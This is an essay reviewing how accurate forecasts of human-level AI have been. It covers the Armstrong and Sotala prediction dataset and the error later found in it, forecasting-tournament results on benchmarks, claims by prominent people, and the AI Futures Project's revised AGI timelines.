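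In 2018, Goertzel's serious forecast was that human-level AI would arrive in less than ten years, or by 2028. At the Prague conference, 37% of the people polled also expected it within ten years. By 2024 Goertzel thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible, as Al-Sibai reported in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. In January 2026 he moved his best guess earlier, to 2027–28. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) called AGI in 2026 "possible, not probable". He also predicted that AI would contribute that year to long-unsolved problems in mathematics, perhaps including the Millennium Prize problems, and he had been proved right by September.

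### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala made the first large collection of such forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to the 1950s and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 implied a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each one to a single year.

Data on past forecasts did not support the popular belief that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Another popular belief, that forecasters always say AI is about twenty years away, held up fairly well. The most common forecast put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when it was made.

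If people in 1970, 1990 and 2010 all say "twenty years", their answers can't depend much on what researchers had achieved by then, and at most one of the three can be right. The latest could still be right. A forecast made in 2012 of 15 to 25 years falls between 2027 and 2037, which many careful forecasters now consider likely.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for whether somebody was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached a date, with "expert authority" among the options. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong and Sotala had probably mistaken this column for a list of experts. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney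 Brooks and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Goertzel, who builds AI for a living, counted as a non-expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace had found the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Sorting the predictions by the forecasters' occupations gives a different result. The median dates below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover predictions made since 2000. The percentages come from Armstrong's re-analysis.

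| Group | Median date | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted 75 or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ by as much as 70 years. The clustering remains among AGI researchers and futurists, but it is much weaker among other AI researchers, who were almost as likely to give a date at least 75 years away. The data are thin, and AI Impacts considered about 30 of the 95 entries dubious for reasons unrelated to expertise. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, cleaning up these entries moves the median date for all the predictions only a little, from 2030 to 2033 or 2037, depending on how one reads the vaguer ones.

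If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, AGI researchers and futurists will have been closer than mainstream AI researchers, even though they are the groups one would most suspect of wishful thinking. Few people would enter either field without expecting AI to matter soon.

### Tournaments and recent surprises

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems, because the organisers define each event and deadline in advance and score the answers. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity involved 169 subject experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

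| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raised all four scores, so it is fairer to count the four outcomes as one large surprise than as four separate ones. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts' figures.

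The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across the 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual answers, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule.

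Todd found the same ranking when he reviewed forecasts of the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders expected it slightly too early. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
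| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (difficult programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
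| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the table were bolder than most people's at the time. He blames his underestimates on two mistakes. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change didn't last. Second, he misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

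The 2054 date comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advances in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd chose these measures and graded his own forecasts. Most of the measures involve answers that a computer can check, which is where AI has improved fastest. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

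### Claims by prominent people

The most quoted short-term predictions have a poor record. By early September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them, and only one had come true. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.

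Five claims are a small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest ones. Some of the failed predictions were also less wrong than they seem. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code in September. Amodei's prediction therefore came true at his own company roughly a year late, about the error that Todd's correction allows for.

The fourth failure is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site grades this by whether AI displaced radiologists, and their number in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton was clearly wrong about the need for radiologists, but this increase doesn't show whether he was also wrong about how well AI would read scans.

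The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this outcome a 2.3% chance. Someone who followed only the loud claims would think that AI always disappoints, the opposite of what they would conclude from the tournament alone.

Other predictions are too vague to score. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* and grades his previous year's forecasts in it. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the latest edition, reports that two of last year's ten were right, five partly right and three wrong. Benaich's newest list ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so Lee asks how anybody will grade it. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has a similar problem. In the comments on jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*,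 a reader argued that the forecast requires only AI that can do what a Nobel laureate can do in hours or days, not AI that makes Nobel-level discoveries. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a definition before estimating the chance at about 6%.

### How one group changed its mind

The AI Futures Project has kept the fullest public record of revisions to its forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, 2026) lists Lifland's and Daniel Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI, by which they mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was about 2070, and by the end of 2020 it was 2030. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 in 2022 after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests that also surprised the tournament's forecasters.

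The table continues from the publication of *AI 2027*. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. The April figures apply this shift to the January dates.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
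| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid 2029 | About mid 2033 |

In August both moved slightly earlier again, and in November the whole group moved to a 35–65% chance before 2028. The forecasts since August are not strictly comparable with the older ones, because they apply only if nobody deliberately slows development.

Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two and a half years later. Several newspapers made the change look larger by comparing 2027, the year he had earlier considered most likely, with a new median. Lifland moved his date later mostly because he and his colleagues had corrected their model and then built a new one, and partly because of evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, mainly because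 of new measurements of what AI could do.

Even then the group didn't move far enough. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that its most aggressive August model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration implied by METR's November report. These forecasters had some of the earliest dates in the field, and progress still appeared faster than they expected.

Their detailed scenarios have held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's 2021 essay forecasting the next five years as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what then happened. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in an earlier grading. They had expected the public to worry about AI far more than it did, and China to have merged its AI projects under government direction by mid-2026.

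The newsletter Second Thoughts objected to the earlier score of 65% because it mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction. AI's measured help to researchers had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the forecasters replied that revenue, which does depend on whether customers find AI useful, had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. Todd's figures support this. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

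### From test scores to dates

A person can forecast AI test scores well without being able to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 people's predictions. Half of these people expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for a test of machine-learning research. They were too high for a programming test and too low for tests of computer use and cybersecurity.

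People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores very slightly less accurately than people who gave later dates, but the difference could easily be chance. A good record on benchmarks therefore doesn't show which group to believe about human-level AI. Lifland and Ege Erdil could agree on every score for the next two years and still disagree by a decade about when it will arrive, because Erdil thinks the benchmarks cover less of a worker's job than Lifland thinks they do. The tests mostly consist of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas an AI company's researchers work on several things at once in millions of lines of code.

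A poor record is more informative, because anyone who gave a late date on the grounds that AI would take decades to solve hard problems in mathematics now needs another reason or an earlier date. But shifting every date by the same proportion would be a mistake. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take 29 years to solve a major open problem, and it took less than two, so their estimate was too long by a factor of about 17. If the same factor applied to the 2023 survey's median of 2047 for machines that do every task, such machines would have arrived in early 2025.

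Revenue is a better guide than test scores to whether AI can do useful work, and forecasters have underestimated it too. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, about half the true figure. This is some evidence against the view that AI is improving only at tests, though customers will pay a lot for AI that helps their workers even if it is far from able to replace them.

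Few forecasts of human-level AI itself will reach their target dates before the end of the decade. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the subject experts 9%.
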